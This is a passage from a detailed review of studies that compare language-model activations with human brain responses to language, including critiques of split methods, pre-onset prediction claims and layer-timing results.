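Language models are trained on far more text than any person reads or hears. If models needed that much text to match brain responses, the match would be a poor guide to how people acquire language. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in its first ten years, already scored close to the maximum. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the study covered only two models and one dataset. It was the reading dataset, so this result also depends on data that have been challenged.

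AlKhamissi and colleagues followed the Pythia models in more detail, with 34 snapshots taken over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. Up to about 128 million tokens, the models predicted brain responses no better than they had with random weights. Their scores then climbed steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and stayed roughly level for the remaining 97% of training. Models of very different sizes followed almost the same curve. Scores for early visual cortex, which responds to how the words look on the screen, hardly changed during training, so the rise was specific to language areas.

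This result may be compatible with the finding about child-sized training, even though 128 million tokens is only about 100 million words. The Pythia figure counts tokens processed, and a model can process the same 100 million words many times. A small amount of text may be enough if the model trains on it for long enough.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested every snapshot to find out what the models were learning as their brain scores rose. Two collections of grammar tests measured formal competence, for example by checking whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. Six tests of world knowledge and reasoning measured functional competence. The grammar scores tracked the brain score significantly better than the functional scores did. The researchers infer that learning grammar "actively drives" the match with brain responses early in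 training.

The data don't fully support this inference. Two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate whether or not one causes the other, and models presumably learn other things early on, such as which words are common and which have similar meanings. The brain score also began to rise before the grammar scores did. The researchers suggest that grammar tests miss partial knowledge because they mark each answer as right or wrong. That may be true, but something other than grammar could equally have caused the early rise.

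In the Pythia models, next-word prediction accuracy and brain score rose together only up to about 2 billion training tokens. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting words, eventually better than people, while their brain scores stayed flat. Their fit to human reading times declined, and in the larger models it moved in the opposite direction to the brain score. The correlation of 0.44 among 43 models from 2021 and earlier may therefore reflect a stage when models were still catching up with people at predicting words.

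AlKhamissi and colleagues based these results on five datasets, including the three that have been challenged, but they used contiguous train-test splits. For the reading dataset, holding out whole topics halved the raw scores of pretrained models.

The size of the match also varied greatly between datasets. The researchers repeated the analysis with SmolLM2-360M, a small model from another family with snapshots at up to 4 trillion training tokens. Its normalised scores were around 100%, sometimes more, on the reading dataset, but never above 5% on recordings of people listening to two stories from the "Narratives" collection. Even a score of 100% represents a small match, because the new ceilings for the two reading experiments were only 0.09 and 0.14, or about 1% and 2% of the variance. The low score for the stories may partly reflect a shortage of data, since two stories provide far less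 to fit than the 20 hours per person in the Texas dataset.

All these models had only been pretrained. Chatbots also undergo instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. Aw and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning aligns LLMs to the human brain*, reported that this raised brain scores by about 6% on average. Their data came partly from the same disputed fMRI datasets. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a study that instead found that larger models match brain responses better, but that instruction tuning does not improve the match. Changing how the data are split can halve a score, so an average difference of 6% is too small to settle whether instruction tuning improves the match.

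### Other languages

Nearly all this work used English text and English-speaking volunteers. *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, *Nature Neuroscience*, 2026) included speakers of 21 languages, combining existing fMRI recordings for twelve languages with new ones for nine more. A shorter account, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (2025), describes the method. Participants listened to a passage in their native language, and 20 multilingual models received the same passage as text. An encoding model then predicted the average activity of the language network.

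Every model predicted brain responses better than chance when the researchers fitted and tested it within one language. Prediction also worked when they fitted the weights on eleven of the first twelve languages and tested them, unchanged, on the twelfth, even when that language belonged to a different family. In a harder test, they fitted the weights on other data, including brain recordings of people reading English sentences or hearing English stories, and tested them on the nine new languages. The predictions still worked, although the people, the texts, the languages and sometimes whether people read or listened differed between fitting and testing. Transfer worked best with models that give a sentence and its translation similar activations.

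de Varda and colleagues conclude that the shared component is probably meaning. Word length and word frequency did not account for the transfer, and they found no evidence that similarity in grammar or sound did. The English recordings they used for fitting included the challenged reading and story datasets. That matters less here than elsewhere, because the test recordings came from other people, and a resemblance between neighbouring images cannot carry over from one person's scan to another's.

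The small number of speakers per language and the averaging of responses over the whole network limit what the transfer can show. The preprint by de Varda and colleagues lists 24 participants for the first twelve languages and 27 for the other nine, so each language had only two or three speakers. The network average could follow how much meaning a passage conveys from moment to moment without reflecting what the words mean.

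*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines models that are much better at one language than others. It uses fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French). The key comparison is between LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, which have the same architecture and size but different training text. The scores below are fractions of the noise ceiling, and XLM-R is a multilingual model added for comparison.

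| Model | Main training language | English | Chinese | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | English (about 90%) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese (about 55%) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | none | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Each model did best on the language that dominated its training. (The abstract names English as Baichuan2's worst language, but in the paper's results it is French.) Comparing languages with each other is risky because a different laboratory collected the recordings for each one. But that can't explain why the two models did best on different languages, because both were tested on the same recordings. Their architecture can't explain it either, because they share it. The test also held out a complete scanning run each time and used none of the challenged datasets, so this is among the more secure results about what training contributes.

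Guo and colleagues also report that scores fall as a language's grammar becomes less like that of the model's main language, especially in a frontal region that many researchers associate with syntax. This trend rests on only three languages, and Baichuan2's scores don't fit it well. The model scored lower on French than on English, even though French grammar is slightly closer to Chinese, presumably because it was trained on more English. For now, the failure to find an effect of grammatical similarity across 21 languages seems to be the better evidence.

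### The models behind these results

Researchers need a model's activations to build an encoding model, so they use models with public weights. The largest in these studies was OPT with 175 billion parameters, and many of the main findings come from models with 7 billion or fewer. Most of the models studied had only been pretrained. The companies behind the strongest models of late 2026 keep the weights private and train the models much further, partly by rewarding successful answers and actions. These models also often write long chains of reasoning before they reply.

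The older models are suitable evidence about what pretraining does, because they show its effect without the effects of later training. They are weaker evidence about the systems people now use. The long plateau in the Pythia and SmolLM2 results suggests that more pretraining would not make a model's activations much more similar to the language network's responses, but the results don't show what extensive training on reasoning and action would do. That training might leave the activations for ordinary sentences almost unchanged, or it might reorganise them.

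The tasks also differ. In all these experiments, the model processed a text that a person was reading or hearing. When a current model works through a problem, it writes its own text, often thousands of tokens long, and these recordings contain no human activity to compare with its activations as it writes. Researchers could run the existing comparisons on the best open models, which are only some months behind, but to study the reasoning, they would also need recordings of people solving the same problems. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that suitable data hardly exist, because experiments on the brain's reasoning areas usually report one average response for all the hard problems and another for all the easy ones.

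## ECoG and MEG studies of the timing of responses

Because each fMRI image covers about six words, the fMRI studies could show that activations carry information about brain activity, but not when that information appears. ECoG and MEG can show when, and researchers have used them to test two hypotheses. If the brain predicts upcoming words as GPT-2 does, recordings should show some trace of a word before the person hears it. If the brain processes a word in the same order as a model's layers, early layers should match brain activity soon after the word begins, and later layers should match it later. Both results would be evidence about the order of processing steps, which bears on whether the two systems share an algorithm.

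### Three proposed principles

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, analysed ECoG recordings from the nine New York patients who listened to a podcast story from the radio programme *This American Life*. They argued that the brain and models like GPT-2 both predict the next word before it arrives, register surprise by comparing the prediction with the actual word, and represent words with contextual embeddings.

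The researchers first asked online participants to guess the next word of the story from up to ten preceding words of the transcript. Participants were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The share of people who guessed a word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it. For example, after "threw down some cookies to try to entice the", people most often guessed "monkeys", and GPT-2 gave it a probability of 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.46 when GPT-2 received only two words of context.

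These participants were trying to predict, whereas the patients just listened. To test whether the patients' brains predicted words anyway, the researchers aligned the recordings so that each word began at time zero. They measured high-frequency power, which tends to follow the firing of nearby neurons, at 161 points from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after. For every electrode and time point, they fitted a separate encoding model that predicts this power from the word's embedding. A good score at −400 milliseconds means that the embedding of "monkeys" predicts activity 400 milliseconds before the speaker begins to say the word.

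With static GloVe embeddings, the scores in 160 left-hemisphere electrodes peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after word onset, but they were already above chance 800 milliseconds before it. Signal filtering can smear activity backwards in time, but here by 93 milliseconds at most. The result also held when the researchers gave each word a list of random numbers that only identified the word, and when they removed word pairs that occurred more than once. Before onset, the previous and current words together predicted activity better than the previous word alone.

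One test used words that GPT-2 predicted incorrectly. For example, after "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2's top prediction was "ocean", but the speaker said "rainforest". In such cases, the patients' brain activity before the word matched the embedding of the word GPT-2 predicted, and their activity afterwards matched that of the word they heard.

For the second principle, the researchers calculated two quantities from GPT-2's probabilities *p*. Entropy, −Σ*p* log *p*, measures uncertainty before the word and is low when one candidate has most of the probability. Surprisal, −log *p* of the actual word, is about 0.3 bits for "monkeys" and 6.6 bits for a word with a probability of 0.01. Neural activity was higher before word onset when entropy was low, and higher around 400 milliseconds after onset when surprisal was high. Surprisal tends to be higher when entropy is high, so the researchers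 computed each quantity's correlation with activity while holding the other constant.

The evidence for the third principle resembles what Jain and Huth found with fMRI. GPT-2's contextual embeddings predicted activity in 208 left-hemisphere electrodes, including 71 where GloVe embeddings had not. The researchers then averaged the embeddings of all occurrences of each word, so that "monkey", for example, had the same embedding throughout the story. This lowered prediction accuracy to GloVe's level. Swapping the embeddings of different occurrences of the same word also lowered accuracy substantially.

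Goldstein and colleagues assigned words to the fitting and test sets at random, and this shuffled split may have inflated the scores. It can't fully explain them, though, because other groups have since obtained good predictions from the same podcast recordings with contiguous or time-separated splits. Goldstein and colleagues also caution that the brain and language models probably implement their shared principles differently, because a transformer is built to process many words in parallel and the brain processes them largely one by one.

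### Does the brain represent a word before hearing it?

A good score before word onset doesn't necessarily mean that the brain predicted the word. In 2026, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, pointed out that neighbouring words carry information about each other in both directions. A word can therefore reveal what came before it. With "Sherlock Holmes", this could happen as follows:

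1. While a listener hears "Sherlock", the brain responds to "Sherlock".
2. Suppose this response falls 400 milliseconds before the onset of "Holmes". The encoding model for −400 milliseconds then has to predict it from the embedding of "Holmes".
3. In the fitting data, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so the regression finds weights that turn the embedding of "Holmes" into the response to "Sherlock".
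4. When "Holmes" occurs in the test data, the encoding model outputs the "Sherlock" response and is usually right.

The listener's brain never needs to know that "Holmes" is coming. Words can also be linked without forming a fixed phrase. For example, "tree" tends to follow words about plants, and nouns tend to follow articles and prepositions.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if each word has only one feature. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the features of neighbouring words, and *r* the correlation between a word's feature and the response to that word. If the response contains nothing else related to the next word, the next word's feature will correlate with that response at *ρ* × *r*. With *ρ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, this correlation is 0.1, half that for the word that caused the response.

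This would also explain why scores before onset are higher for predictable words, which researchers had taken as a second sign of prediction. A word that is easier to predict from the words before it also carries more information about them.

To test the idea, Schönmann and colleagues ran the same analysis on data that reflect the words but can't predict them. They replaced the brain recording first with the static or arbitrary embedding of the word playing at each moment, and then with measurements of the loudness and pitch range of the speech. Both supposed signs of prediction appeared in both replacements, including those made from the podcast that Goldstein's patients had heard. The signs can therefore arise from the structure of language alone.

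They also analysed real MEG recordings. In three people who had listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories for Armeni and colleagues, brain activity was predictable before word onset, with an advantage for predictable words. In a second collection, from 27 people, brain activity before onset was still predictable, but the advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain activity and the speech sound. These participants had heard computer-generated speech, which the experimenters had altered so that neighbouring sounds influenced each other less. The brain results showed the same pattern as the speech sound in both collections, but the comparison isn't decisive because the second has less than a tenth as much data per person.

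One remedy is to subtract from each word's embedding everything that a linear regression can predict from the previous word's embedding. The reduced embeddings no longer predicted the earlier embeddings, but they still predicted the earlier speech sound. The subtraction removes only what the previous embedding expresses, so the rest of the embedding for "Holmes" still identifies the word, and a regression can learn that "Holmes" tends to follow the sound of "Sherlock". It could do the same with the brain's response to "Sherlock". Removing repeated word pairs didn't eliminate the effect either. The two main controls in the 2022 study therefore can't establish that the brain was predicting.

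The test with "ocean" and "rainforest" may have the same problem. GPT-2 predicted "ocean" from the preceding words, so the embedding of "ocean" probably contains more information about those words than the embedding of the unexpected "rainforest" does. That alone could make it match earlier brain activity better.

One reviewer objected that even if word dependencies could produce the effect, they might not be its only cause. Schönmann and colleagues replied that they wanted to establish what counts as evidence of prediction, not to settle whether people predict. They propose counting a score before word onset as evidence only if it is higher for the brain than for a passive baseline such as the sound. In their data, it was not higher. This criterion may be too strict, because brain recordings are much noisier than measurements of the sound, so the brain's raw score could be lower even if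 the brain did predict. Dividing each score by its signal's noise ceiling would make the comparison fairer.

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, used the same ten-hour MEG recordings and the podcast ECoG data, with a gap in time between the fitting and test sets. Removing the influence of the eight preceding words from each embedding hardly changed the scores before word onset, and also removing repeated word pairs lowered them slightly. They conclude that similarity between neighbouring embeddings does not explain these scores. That may be right for the embeddings themselves, but the speech-sound results show that dependencies in the language can remain after this kind of correction.

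Their other two tests are more informative. They reasoned that if the brain activates "Holmes" in advance, activity before the word should resemble activity after it. They fitted an encoding model to activity 300 milliseconds after onset, where the scores were highest, and tested it on earlier activity. The model worked only in a narrow window just before the word, so this overlap accounts for at most about 400 milliseconds of the effect. When they removed the part of the earlier activity that correlated with the later activity, the overlap disappeared, but the ordinary scores before onset remained largely intact. Most of the effect is therefore not an early version of the normal response to the word.

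Next they predicted the response to the current word with and without the embedding of the next word. Adding the next word improved the prediction only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. Words in these recordings are typically 230 to 240 milliseconds apart, so by then the listener was already hearing the next word. Adding the previous word improved the prediction from the start. The next word's embedding apparently adds no information about activity at the onset of the current word beyond what the current word's embedding already provides, as one would expect if the effect came from dependencies between words.

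A reviewer of this preprint argued that the brain might represent predictions differently from words it has heard, perhaps as a rough expectation about meaning. The first test would miss such predictions. Azizpour and colleagues answer that the second test would detect them in any form that a linear regression can capture. However, they gave GPT-2 only 50 tokens of context, excluded words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, and reported few significance tests. They have promised to address all three in a revision. For now, their results are evidence against the early activation of specific words, and weaker evidence against prediction in general.

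After these controls, there is still a reliable statistical link between upcoming words and earlier brain activity, but no good evidence that prediction causes it. Other evidence for prediction doesn't depend on this method. People read predictable words faster, and many studies have found stronger brain responses to surprising words. But these effects come after the word appears, so they might reflect the difficulty of fitting an unexpected word into the sentence. Azizpour and colleagues also cite experiments using EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Activity just before a highly predictable noun differed depending on whether the noun was animate. However, the experimenters had inserted a one-second pause before the noun, which may have given participants time to guess deliberately.

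The dispute also affects claims that the brain predicts further ahead than the next word. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) analysed fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to short stories. It found that brain activity could be predicted better when the embeddings of future words were added to those of the current word, and that frontal areas seemed to predict further ahead than lower-level areas. The paper concluded that the brain makes predictions over several timescales at once, while language models are optimised to predict only nearby words.

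Azizpour and colleagues tried a similar analysis with MEG and ECoG and found that adding upcoming words did not improve predictions of brain activity until people heard those words. They suggest that the results differ because fMRI is slow, which forced the earlier study to average embeddings over 1.5-second windows. An average over several words describes the general content of a passage more than any particular word, so fMRI may have detected an expectation about the broader meaning. It may also have detected no expectation at all, because the next few seconds of a story usually concern the same people and events as the last few, so upcoming words can carry information about what the listener has just heard. In that case, the finding in frontal areas would mean that activity there reflects longer stretches of text, but not necessarily upcoming words.

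If the brain makes predictions, they may also differ from GPT-2's in their units. A 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience* found that people predict by phrase as well as by word, whereas GPT-2 is trained only to predict the next token.

### Stages of processing after a word

The brain and a language model must both begin with the word itself and then relate it to its context. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) traced this progression in 102 Dutch speakers, who read isolated sentences of 9 to 15 words, once during fMRI and once during MEG. The words appeared one at a time, about 650 milliseconds apart. The study compared activations from an image-recognition network given an image of each written word, static embeddings from a language model's input layer, and contextual embeddings from one of its middle layers.

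In the MEG data, the image network's score peaked in visual cortex about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. Static embeddings began to outperform it at around 200 milliseconds, in an area at the base of the left temporal lobe involved in recognising written words. Their advantage peaked at around 400 milliseconds in the left temporal and frontal lobes. The further advantage of contextual embeddings over static ones peaked only after about a second, on both sides of the brain. The researchers speculate that complex sentences slowed the readers down. By then the next word had been on the screen for about 350 milliseconds, so some of this late activity may be a response to that word in its context.

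The contextual embeddings reached average correlations of only 0.048 in fMRI and 0.041 in MEG, which account for less than a quarter of one percent of the variance. The averages include the whole brain, and each response comes from a single reading of a word, so noise lowers the scores considerably. The MEG score was twice the estimated noise ceiling of 0.020, so that estimate was clearly too low. The researchers kept blocks of five sentences together when they divided the data, so the scores don't come from a shuffled split.

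Caucheteux and King also trained a large set of models from scratch, which Schrimpf and colleagues had considered too expensive. They trained 36 versions of the transformer architecture on the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia, half to predict the next word and half to predict a missing word. They saved each model at about 100 stages of training, which gave them some 3,600 networks to compare.

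Models that were more accurate at predicting words tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI. Accuracy also predicted brain score better than model size, amount of training or choice of layer did. The models were all trained on the same text, so differences in the text can't explain this. But they all learned some form of word prediction, so the comparison can't show that word prediction leads to higher brain scores than a quite different training task would. Other abilities that improve during training could also explain the correlation.

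Two further results weaken the link between word prediction and brain score. First, untrained models already scored 0.019 in fMRI and 0.018 in MEG, around 40% of what the trained contextual embeddings achieved. Even a model with random weights passes on some information about the input, such as a word's position in the sentence, and word position also matters in the ECoG reading dataset that Schrimpf and colleagues used. Second, the models that predicted words best did not have the highest brain scores. Among the next-word models, the fMRI score was highest at a prediction accuracy of 32% and the MEG score at 43%, while the most accurate model reached 46%. Similarly, AlKhamissi and colleagues later found that the Pythia models kept improving at word prediction after their brain scores had levelled off.

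*Scale matters* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used the podcast ECoG recordings to test whether larger models match the brain better. It compared models from 82 million to 70 billion parameters, using contiguous splits. Scores rose with the logarithm of model size up to about 7 billion parameters and then levelled off. To separate the effect of size from that of training text, the researchers compared four GPT-Neo models trained on the same text, ranging from 125 million to 20 billion parameters. The larger models scored significantly higher than the smallest in about a third of the 160 electrodes.

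The plateau comes at a smaller model size than the 30 billion parameters that Antonello and colleagues found with fMRI. A shortage of data may partly explain both plateaus. The largest model in the ECoG study has 8,192 activations per token in each layer, and the podcast contains only about 5,000 words. When Hong and colleagues reduced all embeddings to the same length, larger models still did better, although all scores were much lower, so the gain doesn't come only from longer embeddings. The gain also varied between brain areas. It levelled off at 1.3 billion parameters in part of Broca's area, a region of the left inferior frontal gyrus, and at the tip of the temporal lobe. This may help to explain why AlKhamissi and colleagues found no benefit from size within the language network.

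### Layer order and time

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison of processing steps so far, in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*. They again used the nine patients and the podcast, and fitted a separate encoding model for each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers at each of the 161 time points. They then found the time at which each layer's score was highest. If the brain's processing follows the order of the layers, this time should be later for higher layers.

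It did so in three of the four areas they examined. The table gives the correlation between layer number and peak time. "Predicted" words are those GPT2-XL ranked first, and "unpredicted" words are those outside its top five.

| Area | Electrodes | Predicted words | Unpredicted words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near auditory cortex | 28 | no clear order | −0.10 |
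| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The peaks were furthest apart in the temporal pole, at the front end of the temporal lobe. There the first layer matched best about 100 milliseconds before word onset and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after it. Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 2. (A correction by Goldstein and colleagues in April 2026 replaced wrongly drawn plots of these results but changed none of the findings.)

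The high correlations are limited evidence because the 48 peak times are far from independent. Each layer adds to the output of the layer below, so neighbouring layers are very similar. The temporal pole result also comes from only six electrodes.

The way the researchers extracted the embeddings suggests a simpler explanation. Because a listener doesn't know the next word in advance, they took each word's embedding from GPT2-XL's activations at the previous word. For "monkeys" in "to entice the monkeys", they used the activations at "the". The early layers there mostly represent "the", while the last layers have to predict "monkeys". Early layers might therefore match earlier brain activity simply because they represent a word the patients heard earlier. Words in this podcast are about 360 milliseconds apart on average, so a delay of 500 milliseconds between the first and last layers is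 not much longer than the time from one word to the next.

To test this possibility, Goldstein and colleagues replaced the 46 layers in between with linear mixtures of the first and last layers, repeating this 10,000 times with different mixtures. The real layers followed the order of time significantly better, so a steady shift from one word to the next is not enough to explain the result. But this rules out only a linear shift, not other gradual ones. The results in the table give some support to both explanations. In the anterior superior temporal gyrus, the order disappeared when GPT2-XL's prediction was wrong, as expected if the last layers match the brain only because they describe the next word. In the inferior frontal gyrus, the order was almost as strong for unpredicted words, which the simpler explanation accounts for less easily.

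The researchers also tested features from traditional linguistics, which describe each word's sounds, parts, grammatical role and meaning. These predicted brain activity less well than GPT2-XL did and showed no significant order in time. The researchers present this as an advantage of language models over rule-based theories, but acknowledge that other versions of the features might do better. The test of order was also harder for these features to pass, because with four levels instead of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.9 to be significant.

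*Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* (Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that the brain processes speech in an orderly way. The researchers recorded brain activity while people listened to audiobooks, and tracked features ranging from sound to meaning. The activity pattern for each feature changed continuously, more slowly for abstract features than for sensory ones. This allows the brain to keep information about several recent inputs without mixing them up.

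A system that knows no grammar and has no attention heads could also match such a sequence. Its first stage could hold the latest word, its second the average of the last two words, its third the average of the last three, and so on. If activity in the inferior frontal gyrus reflects more context as time passes, this system's early stages could match the earlier activity and its late stages the later activity. The control with straight-line mixtures wouldn't exclude such a system, because an average of three words is not a mixture of the first and last stages.

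A layer's position also doesn't seem to correspond to a fixed stage of processing. Hong and colleagues found that the layer that best matches brain responses is about three-quarters of the way up in the smallest GPT-Neo model but proportionally lower in larger ones, and some fMRI evidence counts against any layer-by-layer match. The ordered peaks are better evidence that models and brains both add context gradually than that they use the same operations.

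## Reanalyses that test for artefacts

Schrimpf and colleagues got their near-100% scores with shuffled splits. Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same three datasets to test how much of GPT2-XL's score depends on the shuffling, and whether features much simpler than activations could produce the rest.

### Recognising neighbouring moments

Suppose a voxel's signal happens to run high during the half-minute in which a volunteer reads a four-sentence passage about beekeeping, perhaps because the volunteer is unusually alert. Sentences 1, 3 and 4 are in the fitting data and sentence 2 is in the test data. All four are about bees, so their activations are similar, and the regression finds weights that turn activations of this kind into a high signal. It then predicts a high signal for sentence 2 and is right, although the weights reflect nothing about how the brain responds to beekeeping.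 Averaging over three readings weakens such swings but doesn't remove them. If the whole passage is in the test data, the fitting data contain nothing from that half-minute, and the shortcut no longer works. (The correlated neighbouring words that complicate ECoG studies are a different problem. They are a property of the text, so a contiguous split doesn't help.)

To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a feature set that encodes only which sentences are neighbours. They started with a table that has one row and one column per sentence, with a 1 in each sentence's own column and 0 everywhere else. They then blurred the 1s within each passage. The row for sentence 2 might read 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 in its passage's four columns, and 0 in the other 380. Anyone who knew where the passages begin and end could fill in this table without reading them. They call it the orthogonal autocorrelated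 sequences model, or OASM. With a contiguous split, the columns of a held-out passage contain only zeros in the fitting data, so the regression can do no better than guess the average response.

With shuffled splits, OASM beat GPT2-XL in both reading experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the experiment with 384 sentences and 62.7% in the experiment with 243. For the ECoG recordings, which change faster than fMRI signals, it accounted for 57%. In the story dataset, where images are two seconds apart instead of eight, OASM explained about a hundred times as much variance as GPT2-XL.

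Sentences in the same passage also resemble each other in meaning, so OASM may partly predict a real response to the topic rather than an artefact, and a shuffled split cannot separate the two. Shuffled splits can also reverse comparisons between layers. In the reading experiments, the layers of GPT2-XL with the highest shuffled scores tended to have the lowest contiguous scores (correlations of −0.93 and −0.76). The early and late layers did better with shuffled splits, while the middle layers did better with contiguous ones. Schrimpf and colleagues' article also shows the middle layers scoring highest, but the scores they released online follow the shuffled pattern. Feghhi and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

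### Sentence length, position and single words

When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages, GPT2-XL still predicted brain responses, but it explained only 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in the two reading experiments. They then added simple features one group at a time, to see how much of this they could account for:

| Features, added step by step | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
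| Sentence's position in its passage, and its length | 39% | 61% |
| + static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| + word senses (a mouse as a rodent or as a computer device) | 86% | 93% |
| + sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

To represent sentence structure, they made 100 versions of each sentence, replacing its content words with random words of the same grammatical type, and averaged GPT2-XL's activations over them. For the static embeddings, they first replaced each pronoun with the noun it stands for, which requires some use of context. When they skipped this step and used the older GloVe embeddings, the figures in the second row were 85% and 90%. The results were also similar when they explained the score of RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT, instead of GPT2-XL's.

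Features that don't relate words to their context can therefore predict most of what GPT2-XL predicts in these data. This doesn't make the predictions spurious, because static embeddings carry information about word meaning, and responding to word meaning is part of understanding language. Sentence position is more ambiguous, because a feature that only counts sentences will also track a change in content if passages tend to introduce their topic first and add details later.

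The same analysis explains why an untrained model can score well. Sentence position and length accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the variance that an untrained GPT2-XL explained, and the model did not significantly improve the prediction in any voxel after correction for the number of tests. Position enters the activations because GPT2-XL adds to every token a list of numbers that depends on the token's place in the text. These lists are random before training, but they are the same for every passage, so two sentences that both come third in their passages get similar ones. Length enters because a step in each layer turns numbers averaging zero into numbers averaging slightly more than zero, so their sum grows with the number of tokens. If each token contributes 0.3 on average, the sum is 3 for a ten-token sentence and 6 for a twenty-token sentence. The untrained scores in these data therefore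 no longer support the suggestion by Schrimpf and colleagues that the transformer architecture itself might make a model's computations more brain-like.

In the ECoG dataset, a feature encoding each word's position in its eight-word sentence accounted for 82% of what the trained GPT2-XL explained. The researchers who collected these recordings had found that activity in many electrodes rises from the first word to the last, and they linked this rise to the construction of the sentence's meaning. Word position may therefore predict activity because it tracks comprehension. But if word position predicts the rise almost as well as GPT2-XL does, GPT2-XL's score is little evidence that the model constructs meaning the way the brain does.

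GPT2-XL predicted the story dataset at chance level. It did better than guessing the average in only one of 60 brain regions, and in none after correction for the number of tests.

### Comparisons between models

The same group at the University of California, Los Angeles, later extended the analysis to 45 models, including 36 that Schrimpf and colleagues had tested. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) used contiguous splits and three ways of pooling tokens. It also corrected a mistake in the original analysis, which had included sentences from other passages in the same topic category in the models' context.

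Schrimpf and colleagues found that models like GPT-2, which use only the preceding words, matched the brain better than models like BERT, which use the words on both sides. This result depended partly on how activations were pooled across tokens. When Hadidi and colleagues kept only the last token's activations, as the original study had done, 51.1% of the pairwise comparisons on the reading data significantly favoured the GPT-like model, but fewer than 10% did when they averaged or summed over all tokens. The last token of these sentences is always a full stop. Its activations presumably summarise the sentence less well in BERT than in GPT-2, where no other token can reflect all the words. Shuffled splits further increased the apparent advantage of GPT-like models.

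The correlation between next-word accuracy and brain score also disappeared when the researchers excluded two static word embeddings, which do poorly on both measures. With the embeddings included, the correlation was significant in all three datasets. Among the 34 models that use context, it was not significant in any dataset, whichever pooling method the researchers used. When they analysed GPT-like and BERT-like models separately, they found one significant correlation, for GPT-like models on the reading data with last-token pooling. Schrimpf and colleagues had also reported that models with high brain scores on one dataset tended to have high scores on the others. Without the static embeddings, this held in only one of nine tests.

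Static embeddings did still score lower than the contextual models on all three datasets, as in the original comparison. To find out why, Hadidi and colleagues tested a baseline containing only position and word rate, meaning the number of words per sentence or per brain image. It matched the static embeddings on the reading data, came close to the contextual models on the ECoG data, and scored higher than the contextual models on the stories. Together with GloVe, it accounted for over 85% of what GPT2-XL explained in the reading data. On its own, it accounted for over 80% in the ECoG data and nearly 100% in the stories, where most of the predictable signal was a drift at the start of each story. Adding GPT2-XL to these simple features significantly improved the prediction in 3.4% of voxels, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the story regions. The results were similar for RoBERTa-Large, a Llama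 3.2 model and the recurrent model RWKV. For the untrained GPT2-XL, position and word rate accounted for more than 98% in every dataset.

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets and say that many studies avoid the faults they describe. They found eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which said so clearly. But of 28 studies they reviewed on other datasets, only one used a shuffled split.

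### The objection from larger datasets

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who worked on several of the podcast ECoG studies, publicly reviewed an earlier version of this paper. In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), he calls it "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological missteps. He mainly worries that readers will take a correction of one line of papers as a verdict on the whole field, as he thinks has happened with earlier corrections in fMRI research. He lists about a dozen studies that kept neighbouring moments together when splitting the data or tested on separate stories, including work by Caucheteux and King, by Huth's group in Texas and by his own collaborators. The list may not be right in every case, since it includes the 2022 podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues, which assigned words to the fitting and test sets at random.

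Nastase also argues that the three datasets are small and unusual, so a result that fails there may hold elsewhere. His main example is the link between a model's next-word accuracy and its similarity to brain responses. Caucheteux and King found this link in about 100 people with both fMRI and MEG, and Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found it in people who had each listened to five hours of stories. Hadidi and colleagues describe the wider evidence on the link as mixed but leaning positive.

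Nastase also objects to the choice of voxels. The localizer task selects voxels that respond strongly to sentences in general, but an encoding model has to predict how a voxel's response differs between sentences. A voxel that responds equally strongly to every sentence has no such differences to predict. Nastase suggests that voxels chosen this way may be unusually easy to model with simple features such as position, though he doesn't know whether they are. Hadidi and colleagues list the same possibility among their study's limitations.

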